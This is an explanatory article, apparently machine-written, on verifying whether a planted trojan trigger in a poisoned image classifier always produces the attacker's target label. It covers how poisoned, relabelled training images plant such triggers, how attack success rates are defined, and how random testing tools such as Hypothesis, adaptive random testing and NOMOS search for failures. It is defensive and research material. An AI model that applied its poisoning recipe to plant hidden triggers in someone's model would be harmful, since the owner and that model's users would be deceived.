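# Testing whether a trojan trigger always produces the target label in a poisoned image classifier

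## How does poisoned training data plant a trojan in an image classifier?

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture one label from a fixed list, such as the ten digits or a set of traffic signs. A trojan is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in the classifier. When a picture contains a particular small pattern, called the trigger, the classifier returns a label the attacker chose, called the target label. On other pictures, it works as its owner expects. Attackers usually plant a trojan by tampering with the labelled pictures the classifier learns from. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the first attack of this kind to 2017.

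### From pixels to a label

To a computer, a greyscale picture is a list of brightness values. The handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard practice dataset, measure 28 by 28 pixels, so each one is a list of 784 numbers. A neural network, the usual kind of image classifier, multiplies these numbers by adjustable constants called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear function, and repeats this over several layers until it arrives at one score per class. For digits that makes ten scores. The output is the class with the highest one:

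$$f(x) = \arg\max_{c} F_c(x)$$

where $F_c(x)$ is the score of class $c$ for the image $x$. Many networks end with a step called softmax, which rescales the scores so that they are positive and add up to one, and people then read them as probabilities. The rescaling leaves their order alone. An image that scores 0.51 for "3" and 0.49 for "8" gets the same label as an image that scores 0.99 for "3", so anyone who sees only the labels cannot tell a narrow win from a wide one.

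Nobody sets the weights by hand. The training procedure runs the labelled images through the model, measures with a loss function how badly the scores fit the labels, changes the weights a little to bring the loss down, and starts again. With $n$ training images $x_i$, their labels $y_i$, and $\theta$ standing for all the weights together, the aim is

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(x_i, y_i, \theta).$$

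The formula contains no terms for strokes, loops or digits, so the classifier can learn any pixel pattern that lowers the loss, including one that an attacker added.

### Poisoning the training set

An attacker can exploit the common practice of gathering training images from many sources, some of them untrustworthy, as Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) point out in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*. *BadNets*, by Gu, Liu and colleagues, introduced the attack and considered a different case, in which a customer pays an outside company to do the training.

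Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to label any digit as 0 when the image has a small white square in its bottom right corner. The attacker copies some randomly chosen training images, paints the corner pixels of each copy white, and changes its label to 0, whatever digit it shows. The copies are added to the training set, and the classifier is then trained as usual.

Stated exactly, a trigger is a set $S$ of pixel positions with a fixed value $t_i$ for each position. Applying it to an image $x$ gives a new image $T(x)$:

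$$T(x)_i = \begin{cases} t_i & \text{if } i \in S \\ x_i & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Everything outside $S$ stays the same. To poison a training image, the attacker adds the trigger and gives the image the target label. The poisoning level is the number of poisoned images in the training set, or their share of it. The share depends on the method, since Gu and colleagues add poisoned copies to the originals while other researchers alter images in place. Adding 6,000 copies to MNIST's 60,000 training images poisons 9.1% of the enlarged set, while altering 6,000 in place poisons 10%.

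The model learns to use the white square because that is the easy way to lower its loss on the poisoned images. A poisoned 7 has strokes like those of thousands of clean images labelled 7, so a model that relies on the strokes predicts 7 instead of the false label and incurs a high loss. The square is the one thing that the poisoned images have in common and the clean ones lack. Turner and colleagues add that stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, gives more weight to images on which the model does badly, so a small number of wrongly labelled images can have a large effect on the trained model.

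Turner and colleagues also tested this explanation by adding the trigger only to images that already belonged to the target class. Because the labels were then correct, the model could classify the images without the trigger, and the attack mostly failed. Even at 25% poisoning, only one choice of target class gave a success rate above 50%. The plain version of the attack therefore depends largely on wrong labels, which also make it fairly easy to spot for anyone who inspects the training data. With 100 poisoned images among 50,000, Turner and colleagues found about 20 of them by looking through the 300 images that a separately trained clean classifier fitted worst.

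The mechanism is easiest to see in logistic regression, where the score for each class is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. For each digit, a white square of 3 by 3 pixels in the corner adds the same amount to the score on every image. Those pixels are normally black, so training can change their weights to favour 0 with almost no effect on clean images. The square then gives 0 a fixed advantage, but whether that is enough for the classifier to output 0 depends on the other 775 pixels, which differ from image to image.

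A deep network combines the trigger's pixels with the rest of the image, so the trigger doesn't add a constant amount to the target label's score. But Gu and colleagues saw something comparable in their network, where some of the first-layer filters, which are small pattern detectors that slide across the image, appeared to respond specifically to the trigger.

### How an attacker judges the result

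Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images, without the trigger, that the model labels correctly. The attacker needs to keep it close to that of an honestly trained model, because the customer will measure it and may reject a model that falls short. This check cannot expose the trojan, because the customer's test images do not carry the trigger.

The attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that receive the target label. Turner and colleagues define it as a conditional probability over test images $x$ with true label $y$:

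$$\Pr\left[\, f(T(x)) = y_{\text{target}} \;\middle|\; y \neq y_{\text{target}} \,\right]$$

The condition after the bar excludes images that already belong to the target class. If the target is 0, a model unaffected by the square will still label nearly every triggered 0 as 0, and counting those images would inflate the trigger's success rate. In a test set with ten equally large classes, a trigger with no effect would score about 10% if they were counted. Current work follows this convention. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned training data, uses CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 10,000 test images in ten classes, and computes the rate on the 9,000 images outside the target class.

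Even when images from the target class are excluded, a model without a trojan can have a success rate above zero. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) reports this rate by source class for models trained on entirely clean labels. Such a model labeled 0.1% of triggered trucks "deer" but 6.1% of triggered dogs "cat", because it confuses dogs with cats. A 6% success rate would therefore indicate a weak trojan in the first case but not in the second.

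The exclusion suits an attacker who wants to know what the trigger contributes. It is less suitable for testing whether the trigger ever fails, because it leaves out failures such as a triggered 0 that the model classifies as a 6.

### The digit experiments

Gu and colleagues started from a small network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, which classified 99.5% of clean MNIST digits correctly. They used two triggers, a single bright pixel and a small pattern of bright pixels. They placed both in the bottom right corner, after checking that it was dark in every clean image, so that no clean digit would set off the trojan.

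The main experiment tested the single-pixel trigger on all 90 pairs of a source digit and a wrong target label. The error on clean images ranged from 0.45% to 0.67%, compared with 0.5% for the network trained without poisoned images. On triggered images, an error means that the attacker did not get the chosen label. The highest such error rate among the 90 pairs was 0.09%, for 1s meant to be classified as 5s. MNIST's test set contains 1,135 ones, so that is probably a single image. A broader attack, in which the trigger was meant to turn every digit into the next one up, failed on 0.56% of triggered images on average. Some runs converged only after training settings such as the step size were adjusted. A larger share of poisoned images made the trigger fail less often but somewhat reduced accuracy on clean images.

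These results showed that the attack works, but the main experiment was narrower than the white-square example because each trojan applied to only one source digit. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) call such a trigger class-conditional in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme. A global trigger sends images of any class to the target label, and it makes sense to ask whether a trigger works on all images only if it is global.

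Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, built the global version on the same MNIST digits. They stamped a white 4-by-4-pixel square in the bottom right corner and poisoned between 10% and 20% of the training data for each of their tasks. On MNIST, the attack success rate was 99.90%, so about one triggered image in a thousand did not get the target label. Accuracy on clean images was 98.54%, compared with 98.88% for a model trained on clean data.

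The attack also works on models simpler than deep networks. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) poisoned 5%, 10% or 20% of only 8,000 training digits, using a 3 by 3 white square and the target label 0. Accuracy on clean images changed by at most 1.15 percentage points and rose slightly in a few cases. The attack success rate was 100% at all three poisoning levels for a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, and between 98.56% and 98.89% for logistic regression. Roughly 1,800 test images were outside the target class, so a 98.56% success rate means that about 26 triggered digits received a label other than 0.

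### Triggers and adversarial perturbations

A trojan trigger is easy to confuse with an adversarial perturbation, a better-known weakness of classifiers. An adversarial perturbation is a small change, often too faint for a person to notice, that an attacker computes for one image so that the model mislabels it. Wang and colleagues identify two differences. A trigger is one pattern for all images, while a perturbation made for one image does not work on others. A trigger also has no effect unless someone has put a trojan into the model, but a perturbation can fool an honestly trained model.

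Only the second of these holds completely. Reese and colleagues note that researchers can also compute universal perturbations that work on many images at once, and that attackers can use an adversarial perturbation as a trigger. The two then look very similar from the outside, because in both cases a patch is added to the image and the label changes. Partly for this reason, the evaluators in the US programme trained their test models to resist adversarial attacks, to make the difference between a planted weakness and a discovered one larger.

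A planted backdoor is also called a trojan. NIST's glossary uses "trojan" and "backdoor pattern" interchangeably, and Reese and colleagues define a trojan as a backdoor in a neural network. *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, by Liu, Ma and colleagues, was an early paper to prefer "trojan". Their attacker takes a finished model, computes a trigger that strongly excites a few of its neurons, and retrains part of the network on synthetic images, without seeing the original training data. This method differs from the one in BadNets but produces the same type of behaviour, and the choice of word doesn't affect the question of whether a trigger always works.

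### What a tester can see

A tester with black-box access to a finished model can only submit images and read the outputs, which may include the scores or just the winning label. With white-box access, the tester also knows the weights and can follow the arithmetic from the pixels to the scores. NIST uses these terms for attackers, and its white-box attacker has the training data as well, with a range of "gray-box" cases in between. The weights are the important part for checking an existing model, because they and the network's layout determine the output for every possible image.

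Much of the research on trojans, including *Neural Cleanse*, assumes a defender who does not know the trigger and wants to find out whether a model has one. A tester who knows the trigger can instead measure how reliably it works. Researchers often describe that reliability in absolute terms. Liu and colleagues write that any valid input with the trigger will make the model produce the chosen output, but they report success on 96.58% of triggered inputs from the original data and 97.15% of triggered inputs from elsewhere. Those figures cover all their trojaned models, including a speech recogniser and a text classifier as well as image models. NIST likewise describes "any image that includes the trigger" as being assigned to the target class.

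A measured rate of 100% is better evidence than a verbal claim, but it covers only the images tested. Khan and Abusaqer tested their random forest on about 1,800 handwritten digits, all from the same collection as the training data. Wang and colleagues remark that a neural network's correct answers on test images guarantee nothing about its answers on untested ones. Likewise, a poisoned model can give the attacker's label to every triggered test image and still give another label to a triggered image outside the test set. Settling whether the trigger always works requires finding such an image or showing that none exists.

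## What does it mean for a trigger to work every time, and what counts as a violation?

Sharma and colleagues (2021), who built the testing tool MLCheck, gave the claim that a trigger always works an exact form. In their definition, an attack consists of a set $S$ of trigger pixels, a value $t_i$ for each pixel in $S$, and a target label $z$. A model $f$ is vulnerable to the attack if, for every input $x$,

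$$\big(x_i = t_i \text{ for all } i \in S\big) \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) = z.$$

This is the attack property. MLCheck takes it as a short piece of code, but the formula is enough to work out what would break it. An implication is false only when its left side holds and its right side does not, so an image without the trigger can never break the property, whatever label it gets. The property fails exactly when

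$$\text{there is an } x \text{ with } x_i = t_i \text{ for all } i \in S \text{ and } f(x) \neq z.$$

Such an $x$ is a violation. It carries the trigger, its other pixels can have any values, and the model gives it a label other than $z$. In terms of scores, the target margin

$$m(x) = F_z(x) - \max_{c \neq z} F_c(x)$$

is negative at a violation. A margin of exactly zero means a tie, and then the outcome depends on how the model breaks ties. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, gives every tie to the label that comes first in the list, so that each input has exactly one label.

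One input is enough to show a violation. The tester runs the model on it once and compares the label with $z$, without needing to know what the image shows or whether it shows anything. Fairness violations are harder to show. Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks and Its Security Applications*, consider a network that recommends salaries for new employees, where the worry is that the recommendation depends on gender. To check this, the tester has to run the model on two applicants who differ only in gender and compare the results.

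The attack property describes what the attacker wants, so a violation is an image on which the attack failed. This reverses ordinary software testing, where a property describes what the owner wants and a violation is a bug. A violation refutes the claim that the trigger always works, but it does not mean the model is safe. If a trigger works on 99.99% of images, the model has violations and is "not vulnerable" under the definition, although its owner has every reason to worry. The same is true of the digit classifier in *Neural Cleanse*, whose trigger occasionally failed.

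Everything above assumes that the tester knows the trigger. Wurm also studies a version in which the tester knows only the trigger's position and the pixel values it may use. The tester must decide whether some choice of those values would send every input to the target label. For networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, Wurm proves that this version is one level higher than the known-trigger version in a standard ranking of hard problems. If a widely believed assumption of complexity theory is true, no tester can always solve this version with a number of known-trigger checks that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

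### A model with two pixels

A made-up model with only two pixels is small enough to work through completely. Both pixels take values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The trigger is $x_1 = 1$, and there are two labels, the target label and one other. The target margin is

$$m(x_1, x_2) = w\,x_1 - 0.1 - 4\max(0,\; x_2 - 0.2).$$

The number $w$ is the model's learned weight for the trigger pixel. The constant $-0.1$ slightly favors the other label. The last term comes from a ReLU unit and counts against the target label when $x_2$ is brighter than 0.2.

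On a clean image, with $x_1 = 0$, the margin is at most $-0.1$, so the model never gives the target label. On a triggered image, the first term becomes $w$, and the margin is negative when

$$x_2 > 0.2 + \frac{w - 0.1}{4}.$$

For $w = 3.1$ this boundary is 0.95. A triggered image with $x_2 = 0.5$ has a margin of 1.8 and gets the target label, while one with $x_2 = 0.97$ has a margin of $-0.08$ and is a violation. For $w = 3.26$ the boundary moves up to 0.99. For $w = 3.4$ it is 1.025, which is brighter than white, so no valid input is a violation. We can confirm this by calculating the margin at $x_2 = 1$. The margin never rises as $x_2$ gets brighter, so this is the worst valid case, and the margin there is still 0.1. This check covers infinitely many inputs, which no collection of test images could do, but it requires knowing the formula.

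Now suppose no available test image has $x_2$ above 0.9. All three models then have an attack success rate of 100%, although two of them have violations.

### Always, or at a given rate

Most backdoor researchers require less than the attack property. Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025), in *DeBackdoor*, write that most attacks require a success rate above 95%, which allows almost 500 failures on 10,000 test images. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, define a trigger as a small change to the image after which the model gives the target label with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon_2$, for some small constant $\varepsilon_2$. Pham and Sun (2022), in *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, give the reason for allowing failures. Ideally every stamped image would receive the target label, but experiments with existing attacks show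 that some do not.

In *VPN*, Sun, Usman and colleagues first call a network successfully poisoned if every image in a finite test set gets the target label once it carries the trigger, and then loosen this definition to allow up to $k$ misses. Without that allowance, none of their four poisoned digit classifiers would count as successfully poisoned on the full test set, because their success rates were between 98.9% and 99.9%. Their two traffic-sign classifiers reached 100%, but this still doesn't settle whether the attack property holds. The choice of $k$ is open and can be very generous. In the digit experiments, Sun and colleagues used 16 images and allowed 15 misses, so their search could stop at a trigger that worked on only one image.

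A sample can give good evidence about a rate, and Pham and Sun use this to show that a network has no trigger with, say, 90% success. If such a trigger existed, it would work on all five randomly drawn images with probability $0.9^5$, or about 59%. Their program repeatedly draws five images and tries to prove that no trigger of the given size works on all five. If it can prove this for clearly more than 41% of the draws, a trigger with 90% success is very unlikely to exist. For one digit network and the target label 0, the program needed 95 draws. Sampling cannot support the attack property in the same way, because one violation among the untried inputs would make it false.

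A trigger can have a success rate of exactly 100% and still not work every time. With $w = 3.3$ in the two-pixel model, the boundary is exactly 1, and a triggered image with $x_2 = 1$ has a margin of zero. If the model gives ties to the other label, that image is the only violation. A value of $x_2$ drawn at random from the continuous range between 0 and 1 has probability zero of being exactly 1, so the trigger works with probability 1 even though the attack property is false.

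### Which inputs count

"For every input" is incomplete until the tester fixes the input domain, and the choice can change the answer. For the two-pixel model, these are the violations among the triggered inputs:

| Allowed values of $x_2$ | $w = 3.1$ | $w = 3.26$ | $w = 3.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test images, none above 0.9 | none | none | none |
| Black or white only | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | none |
| 256 evenly spaced grey levels | 13 of 256 | 3 of 256 | none |
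| All real values from 0 to 1 | 5% of the range | 1% of the range | none |
| All real numbers | above 0.95 | above 0.99 | above 1.025 |

Natural images are the narrowest choice of domain, for instance the MNIST test digits with the trigger stamped on them. The trigger's corner is dark in every clean digit, so without stamping, the test set would contain no triggered inputs. Every model would then satisfy the property, because no input could violate it. Wurm's formulation avoids this problem by overwriting the trigger pixels of each input in the domain before the model classifies it. A harder problem is that nobody has a formula that separates natural images from other images, such as a handwritten 7 from a scribble, so a tester can sample natural images but cannot use a logic solver to search all of them.

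The set of all valid pixel values has an exact boundary, but the set is enormous. With a 3 by 3 trigger, a 28 by 28 greyscale image has 775 free pixels with 256 possible levels each, so there are about $10^{1866}$ triggered inputs. Nearly all of them look like random noise. Baluta and colleagues shrink the digits to 10 by 10 pixels, each black or white, which still leaves $2^{96}$ triggered inputs. On their networks, the trigger's success rate over that whole set could differ greatly from its success rate on test images.

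Many analysis tools treat pixels as real numbers, which adds values between the grey levels that an image file can contain and can reverse the verdict. One network that Wurm constructs has a single input and gives the same label at 0 and 1, but a different label for values between 0.25 and 0.625. If that input is a free pixel and the label at 0 and 1 is the target, the attack property holds for black-and-white images but fails once grey is allowed. Wurm uses the example to warn that searches for unknown triggers may settle on an in-between value that no attacker could use, and so make a clean network look backdoored. Dropping the limits of 0 and 1 is worse still, since the model with $w = 3.4$ then has violations that are brighter than white.

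NIST's phrase "any image that includes the trigger" covers every valid combination of pixel values, so that is the natural set of images for a literal test of the claim. An attacker who stamps the trigger onto real photographs only needs it to work on such photographs, not on random noise.

Rounding can also affect the label. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes how to build a backdoor that changes the label only when the top-left pixel is bright enough and the computer calculates with 32-bit precision. The same weights and image can then produce different labels on different machines. For a result to apply to the model in use, $f$ has to mean the program as its owner runs it, including how it rounds.

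### Misplaced and faded triggers

An image is not a triggered input if its square is one pixel too far to the left or is light grey instead of white. If the model labels such an image correctly, the attacker has failed in practice, but the attack property can still hold because it covers only triggered inputs.

These failures are an obstacle for attackers. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020) reports that the attack was sensitive to changes in the trigger's position or appearance from the version used in training. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) reports that a physical trigger, such as a black earring, is considerably less effective when it is not on the face. Similarly, the two-pixel model with $w = 3.4$ has no violations when the trigger pixel is 1, but if the pixel fades to 0.9, the model stops giving the target label whenever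 $x_2$ is above 0.94.

A definition can cover such cases by allowing the trigger to vary. Sikka, Sur and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions*, let one clean image have many triggered versions, with triggers of different shapes, colours, sizes and positions, and require the target label for all of them. This property is stronger, so a classifier can violate it in more ways. Abad and colleagues instead treat robustness as a separate assumption, under which most small disturbances of a triggered image, such as those from JPEG compression or resizing, don't change the target label. Separating robustness from the definition of the trigger makes a test result easier to interpret. If the trigger has fixed pixels and fixed values, only a failure on an exact copy is a violation, and a failure on a faded copy is evidence about robustness.

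### Satisfying the property without a trojan

A classifier that outputs $z$ for every image satisfies the attack property for every possible trigger, because the property constrains only triggered inputs. This classifier contains no hidden rule and needs no poisoned data, and its accuracy would be 10% with ten equally common classes. Popovic and colleagues exclude this case by also requiring a backdoored model to classify clean images as an equivalent clean model would. The two-pixel model passes a similar check, since it never outputs the target label when $x_1 = 0$.

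Very large triggers cause a related problem. If $S$ contains every pixel, every triggered input is the same image, so any image that the model labels $z$ counts as a trigger that always works. Pham and Sun remark that replacing the whole image is of little practical interest, and they limit the trigger's size.

Even if a small trigger always works on an otherwise accurate model, that does not prove somebody planted it. Reese and colleagues found that models can learn shortcuts from ordinary training data, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds, and that attackers may be able to exploit these "natural trojans" much like planted ones. Pham and Sun generated triggers with reasonably high success rates for some supposedly benign networks. This uncertainty about a trigger's origin matters much less to a tester who already knows the model was poisoned.

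### Attacks on one source class

The attack property suits a global trigger but is too broad for a class-conditional one, which is meant to work only on chosen source classes. *BadPatches* (2025) calls attacks with such triggers source-specific. Suppose an attacker wants the classifier to label triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. The classifier should still label a triggered yield sign as a yield sign, but the attack property would count that label as a violation even though the attack worked as planned.

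The property therefore needs a restriction. Sikka and colleagues use a set $C_s$ of source classes that does not include the target label. For a fixed trigger, with $T(x)$ again standing for the image $x$ after stamping, their condition becomes

$$f(x) \in C_s \;\Rightarrow\; f(T(x)) = z \quad \text{for every } x.$$

With this restriction, the tester has to run the model twice, once without the trigger and once with it, much as in the salary example, because the left side depends on the model's label for the clean image. Using the image's true class instead saves one run, but it makes sense only for images that have a true class. Static has none, so the domain is again limited to natural images. The same problem arises when the target depends on the original class, as in the attack that turned every digit into the next one up.

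A source-specific attacker also wants triggered images from other classes to keep their usual labels, which requires a separate property. *T-Backdoor* (2026) reports results for both aims on a version of CIFAR-10 recorded with an event camera, a sensor that registers changes in brightness. With three source classes, the attack success rate was between 79% and 84%, depending on the type of trigger. The false trigger rate, which measures how often the trigger also takes effect on other classes, was between about 27% and 41%.

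## How do random tests search for a violation, and when do they miss it?

In the simplest search for a violation, the tester generates triggered inputs at random and runs the model on each, stopping at the first violation. This requires only black-box access. Whether it works depends on how the tester generates the inputs and how rare violations are.

### Generating triggered inputs

Programmers call this property-based testing. The tester states an assumption about the input and an assertion about the output, and a tool generates inputs that meet the assumption and checks the assertion on each. The attack property already has this form. In Hypothesis, a tool of this kind for Python, a direct translation for a two-pixel trigger looks like this:

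```python
@given(images())
def test_attack(x):
    assume(x[0] == 200 and x[1] == 35)   # the trigger
    assert predict(x) == 4               # the target label
```

`images()` stands for a generator of whole images. The `assume` line discards an image unless its first two pixels have the right values. If each pixel takes one of 256 grey levels with equal chance, one image in $256^2 = 65{,}536$ passes on average. Hypothesis does not count discarded inputs as tests, so 100 tests would take about 6.5 million images. A seven-pixel trigger appears on average in one of every $256^7$ images, or about $7 \times 10^{16}$. A computer that generated a million images a second would need about 2,300 years, on average, to produce one.

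Hypothesis gives up long before that and raises an error called "Unsatisfiable", which means it ran out of time or attempts before finding enough inputs that meet the assumption. The error therefore doesn't show whether the model has violations. In a logic solver, the same word would mean that no solution exists, which is a much stronger result. According to Hypothesis' *Changelog*, the tool used to stop after ten times as many attempts as the requested number of tests. Since January 2026 it has stopped once there is 99% confidence that fewer than 1% of inputs would pass. Under either rule, it would stop before finding enough inputs with a two-pixel trigger.

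Sharma and colleagues got this error when comparing Hypothesis with MLCheck. They shrank the MNIST digits to 10 by 10 pixels and used four triggers, including one of two pixels and one of seven. Hypothesis failed on every poisoned classifier, typically after about 40 minutes. They suspect that 100 input values were too many for the tool. That may explain the 40 minutes, but the error itself suggests that the assumption about the input caused the failure. In another experiment, where the property assumed nothing about the input, Hypothesis ran without the error on models with 50 input values and found violations in several of them. The paper does not include the Hypothesis code, so discarded images are a likely but unconfirmed explanation.

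Making the function return early whenever the trigger is missing would avoid the error, but it is worse because Hypothesis counts an early return as a passed test, as its *Adapting strategies* explains. The run would then report 100 passes, possibly without trying a single triggered image.

A better solution is to set the trigger pixels directly. In Hypothesis, the tester can use `.map()` to pass every generated image through the stamping function $T$, and then drop the assumption. Every image is then a triggered input, whatever the size of the trigger. If the generator draws each pixel independently, stamping doesn't distort the sample, because the free pixels have the same distribution as in images that would have survived discarding.

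### How many tests are enough

Let $p$ be the chance that one randomly drawn triggered input is a violation. When the tester draws uniformly from the whole input domain, $p$ is the violation share. A single test misses with probability $1-p$, and $N$ independent tests all miss with probability $(1-p)^N$, so

$$\Pr[\text{at least one violation in } N \text{ tests}] = 1 - (1-p)^N.$$

For the chance of finding a violation to reach 95%, $N$ must be at least $\ln 0.05 / \ln(1-p)$. In the two-pixel model from the previous section, violations make up 5% of the triggered range when $w = 3.1$, so 59 tests are enough. When $w = 3.26$, they make up 1%, and the tester needs 299 tests. Stopping at 59 would then give only a 45% chance of finding one.

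| Violation share | Average tests until the first violation | Tests for a 95% chance | Chance of success in 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 59 | 99.4% |
| 1% | 100 | 299 | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 | 9.5% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 29,956 | 1% |

The last column matters because Hypothesis runs 100 tests by default. According to Hypothesis' *API Reference*, that default suits a check that programmers run repeatedly, and tens of thousands of tests are reasonable for a check that runs only once. Programmers usually check a finished model only once.

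The same formula helps to interpret a run that found nothing. Such a run would be surprising if violations were common. Its probability falls below 5% when $(1-p)^N < 0.05$, or, after taking logarithms, when

$$N \ln(1-p) < \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so the condition becomes $p > 3/N$. After $N$ tests without a violation, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that $p$ is below about $3/N$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The limit is 1% after 300 tests without a violation and 0.03% after 10,000. If $p$ were above the limit, fewer than one run in twenty would find no violation, so the 95% describes the reliability of the method, not the probability that the attack property holds.

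The limit never reaches zero, and a tiny share of a large input domain is still a huge number of images. A 10 by 10 image with a two-pixel trigger has 98 free pixels and about $10^{236}$ triggered versions. After a million tests with no violation, the limit would still allow about $3 \times 10^{230}$ violations.

The limit also holds only for the distribution that the tests came from. In the two-pixel model with $w = 3.1$, $p$ is 5% for uniform draws from the full range but zero for the stamped test images, because they never include a violation.

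Conversely, a test on a million images of random pixels could miss a violation that occurs on many ordinary handwritten sixes. Handwritten digits are mostly black, whereas nearly all random images have an average brightness between 0.41 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the average of 98 independent, uniformly random pixels has a standard deviation of only 0.03.

Hypothesis samples from neither of these distributions. Its standard generator for whole numbers favours some values, and a release in January 2026 made powers of 2 more common. These unusual values often expose programming mistakes, but a run that finds no violation limits $p$ only for Hypothesis's own uneven distribution. To infer anything about the violation share, the tester needs independent, uniform draws.

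### Spreading the tests out

Independent draws sometimes land close together, and the second of two similar inputs usually adds little. Chen, Leung and Mak (2004), in *Adaptive Random Testing*, give the example of a program that should check whether $x + y$ is greater than 4 but checks whether it is greater than 3. The inputs that go wrong form a strip across the plane. Once the input (2.2, 2.2) has passed, (2.1, 2.1) is a poor choice for the next test. Their method keeps the tests apart:

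1. Run the program on one random input.
2. Draw ten new random candidates.
3. For each candidate, find the distance to the nearest input already tested.
4. Run the candidate for which this distance is largest.
5. Stop if it fails. Otherwise, add it to the tested inputs and go back to step 2.

With $C$ for the candidates and $E$ for the inputs already tested, steps 3 and 4 choose

$$c^* = \arg\max_{c \in C}\; \min_{e \in E}\; \lVert c - e \rVert.$$

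In the two-pixel model, suppose the tester has already tried $x_2 = 0.3$ and $x_2 = 0.7$, and draws three candidates, 0.35, 0.55 and 0.97. Their distances to the nearest earlier test are 0.05, 0.15 and 0.27. The tester runs the farthest candidate, 0.97, which is a violation when $w = 3.1$. The example favours this method because the method tends to choose inputs near the edges of the domain, and the violations here lie at an edge.

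The method relies on failures forming clusters. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) reports that earlier studies of ordinary software found strips and blocks of failing inputs more often than isolated points. There is good reason to expect clusters in neural networks too, because a typical network's scores change continuously with the pixel values. If the target margin is negative at one triggered input, it is also negative at all sufficiently similar ones. But the region of failing inputs can be small, even narrower than one grey level.

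Chen and colleagues tried the method on 12 numerical programs with errors they had inserted. It reduced the average number of tests before the first failure by 34% to 52% on nine of the programs, and by 11% or less on the other three. On one program with four inputs, the average fell from 1,431 to 686. None of the 12 had more than four inputs, while a small digit image has about a hundred.

Choosing the candidate farthest from earlier tests makes little difference when images have 98 free pixels. Two random values of a single pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, are 0.33 apart on average, with a standard deviation of 0.24. Two random images with 98 free pixels are about 4.04 apart on average, with the same standard deviation, so all ten candidates are about equally far from every image already tested. Random tests also can't cover the space evenly. Dividing each pixel's range into a dark half and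 a light half produces $2^{98}$ boxes, about $3 \times 10^{29}$, and a thousand tests can reach at most a thousand of them.

Measuring the distances also takes time. With ten candidates per test, 1,000 tests require about 5 million distances, and each distance between 10 by 10 images takes about 100 multiplications. One of the networks that Sharma and colleagues tested has a single hidden layer of 100 units and takes only about 11,000 multiplications to classify an image. The multiplications used to measure distances would therefore be enough to run about 45,000 more plain random tests. For a much larger network, running the model would take most of the time, and the distances would matter less.

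Arcuri and Briand (2011), in *Adaptive random testing*, reached a similarly negative conclusion about ordinary software after experiments on 3,727 programs with artificial faults. Once they included the time for calculating distances, the method was too slow for most practical uses. Even with equal numbers of tests, it did only slightly better than plain random testing. They also criticised earlier studies for using programs that failed unrealistically often. Huang, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Cost-effective Adaptive Random Testing*, sped up the method by searching for an approximate nearest neighbour instead of the exact one, and found failures about as effectively as the original method. The approximation doesn't make distances in 98 dimensions more informative.

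After Hypothesis failed, Sharma and colleagues wrote their own adaptive random tester for triggers. It found violations in many lightly poisoned digit classifiers but in none of the heavily poisoned ones. They did not compare it with plain random testing on images whose trigger pixels were already set, so its successes may come more from testing images that contain the trigger than from spreading those images out.

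If a tester can see the model's scores, they are a better guide for the search than distance. Hypothesis's `target()` function takes a number after each test and steers later inputs towards higher values. Passing it the negative of the target margin would favour inputs on which the target label wins more narrowly. In the two-pixel model, this would push $x_2$ upwards from any value above 0.2, towards the violations. According to the documentation, the effect becomes noticeable above 1,000 tests and obvious at around 10,000, though a badly chosen number can lead the search away from failures. When the model returns only labels, they can't guide the search because they are identical for all triggered inputs that get the target label.

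### NOMOS and LAZ

Later testing tools have made it easier to state properties that involve several runs of a machine-learning model. *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, 2023) introduced NOMOS, a language in which the tester writes a precondition, Python code that calls the model, and a postcondition. NOMOS turns these into a test program that draws inputs from a source the tester supplies and draws again whenever an input fails the precondition. In the paper's experiments, the source for all the classifiers was the test set.

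For a trojan trigger, the tester would have to stamp the trigger onto the test images instead of using it as a precondition, because NOMOS would otherwise keep drawing clean test images forever. The language has a function for changing individual input values, which makes stamping possible. The tests would still draw only on images in the test set, however, so they would miss violations on other images.

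Christakis and colleagues checked 32 properties with 5,000 tests each and found violations of 26. One of these properties required that if a model classifies a blurred digit correctly, it also classifies the sharp original correctly. The tests found an average of 15.6 different violations of this property, or roughly three or four per thousand tests. At that rate, a run of 100 tests would probably find none.

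*Lazy Testing of Machine-Learning Models* (Isychev, Wüstholz and Christakis, 2025) presents LAZ, which makes such tests faster by skipping calls to the model that cannot change the result. If the model gets the blurred digit wrong, the property holds for that pair whatever label the original receives, so LAZ doesn't run the original. LAZ also tries different call orders on a small part of the tests and keeps the fastest. On the same 32 properties, it found as many violations as NOMOS and ran a median of 33% more tests per second.

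Neither paper includes a trojan trigger among its properties. LAZ would have no calls to skip when testing the plain attack property, because each test needs its only call to decide the result. It could help with source-specific attacks, where the tester runs each image with and without the trigger. If the triggered version gets the target label, the property holds for that image regardless of the clean version's label. So if the trigger usually works, running the triggered version first would make the second call unnecessary in most tests.

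## How does MLCheck find violations with a substitute model and a logic solver?

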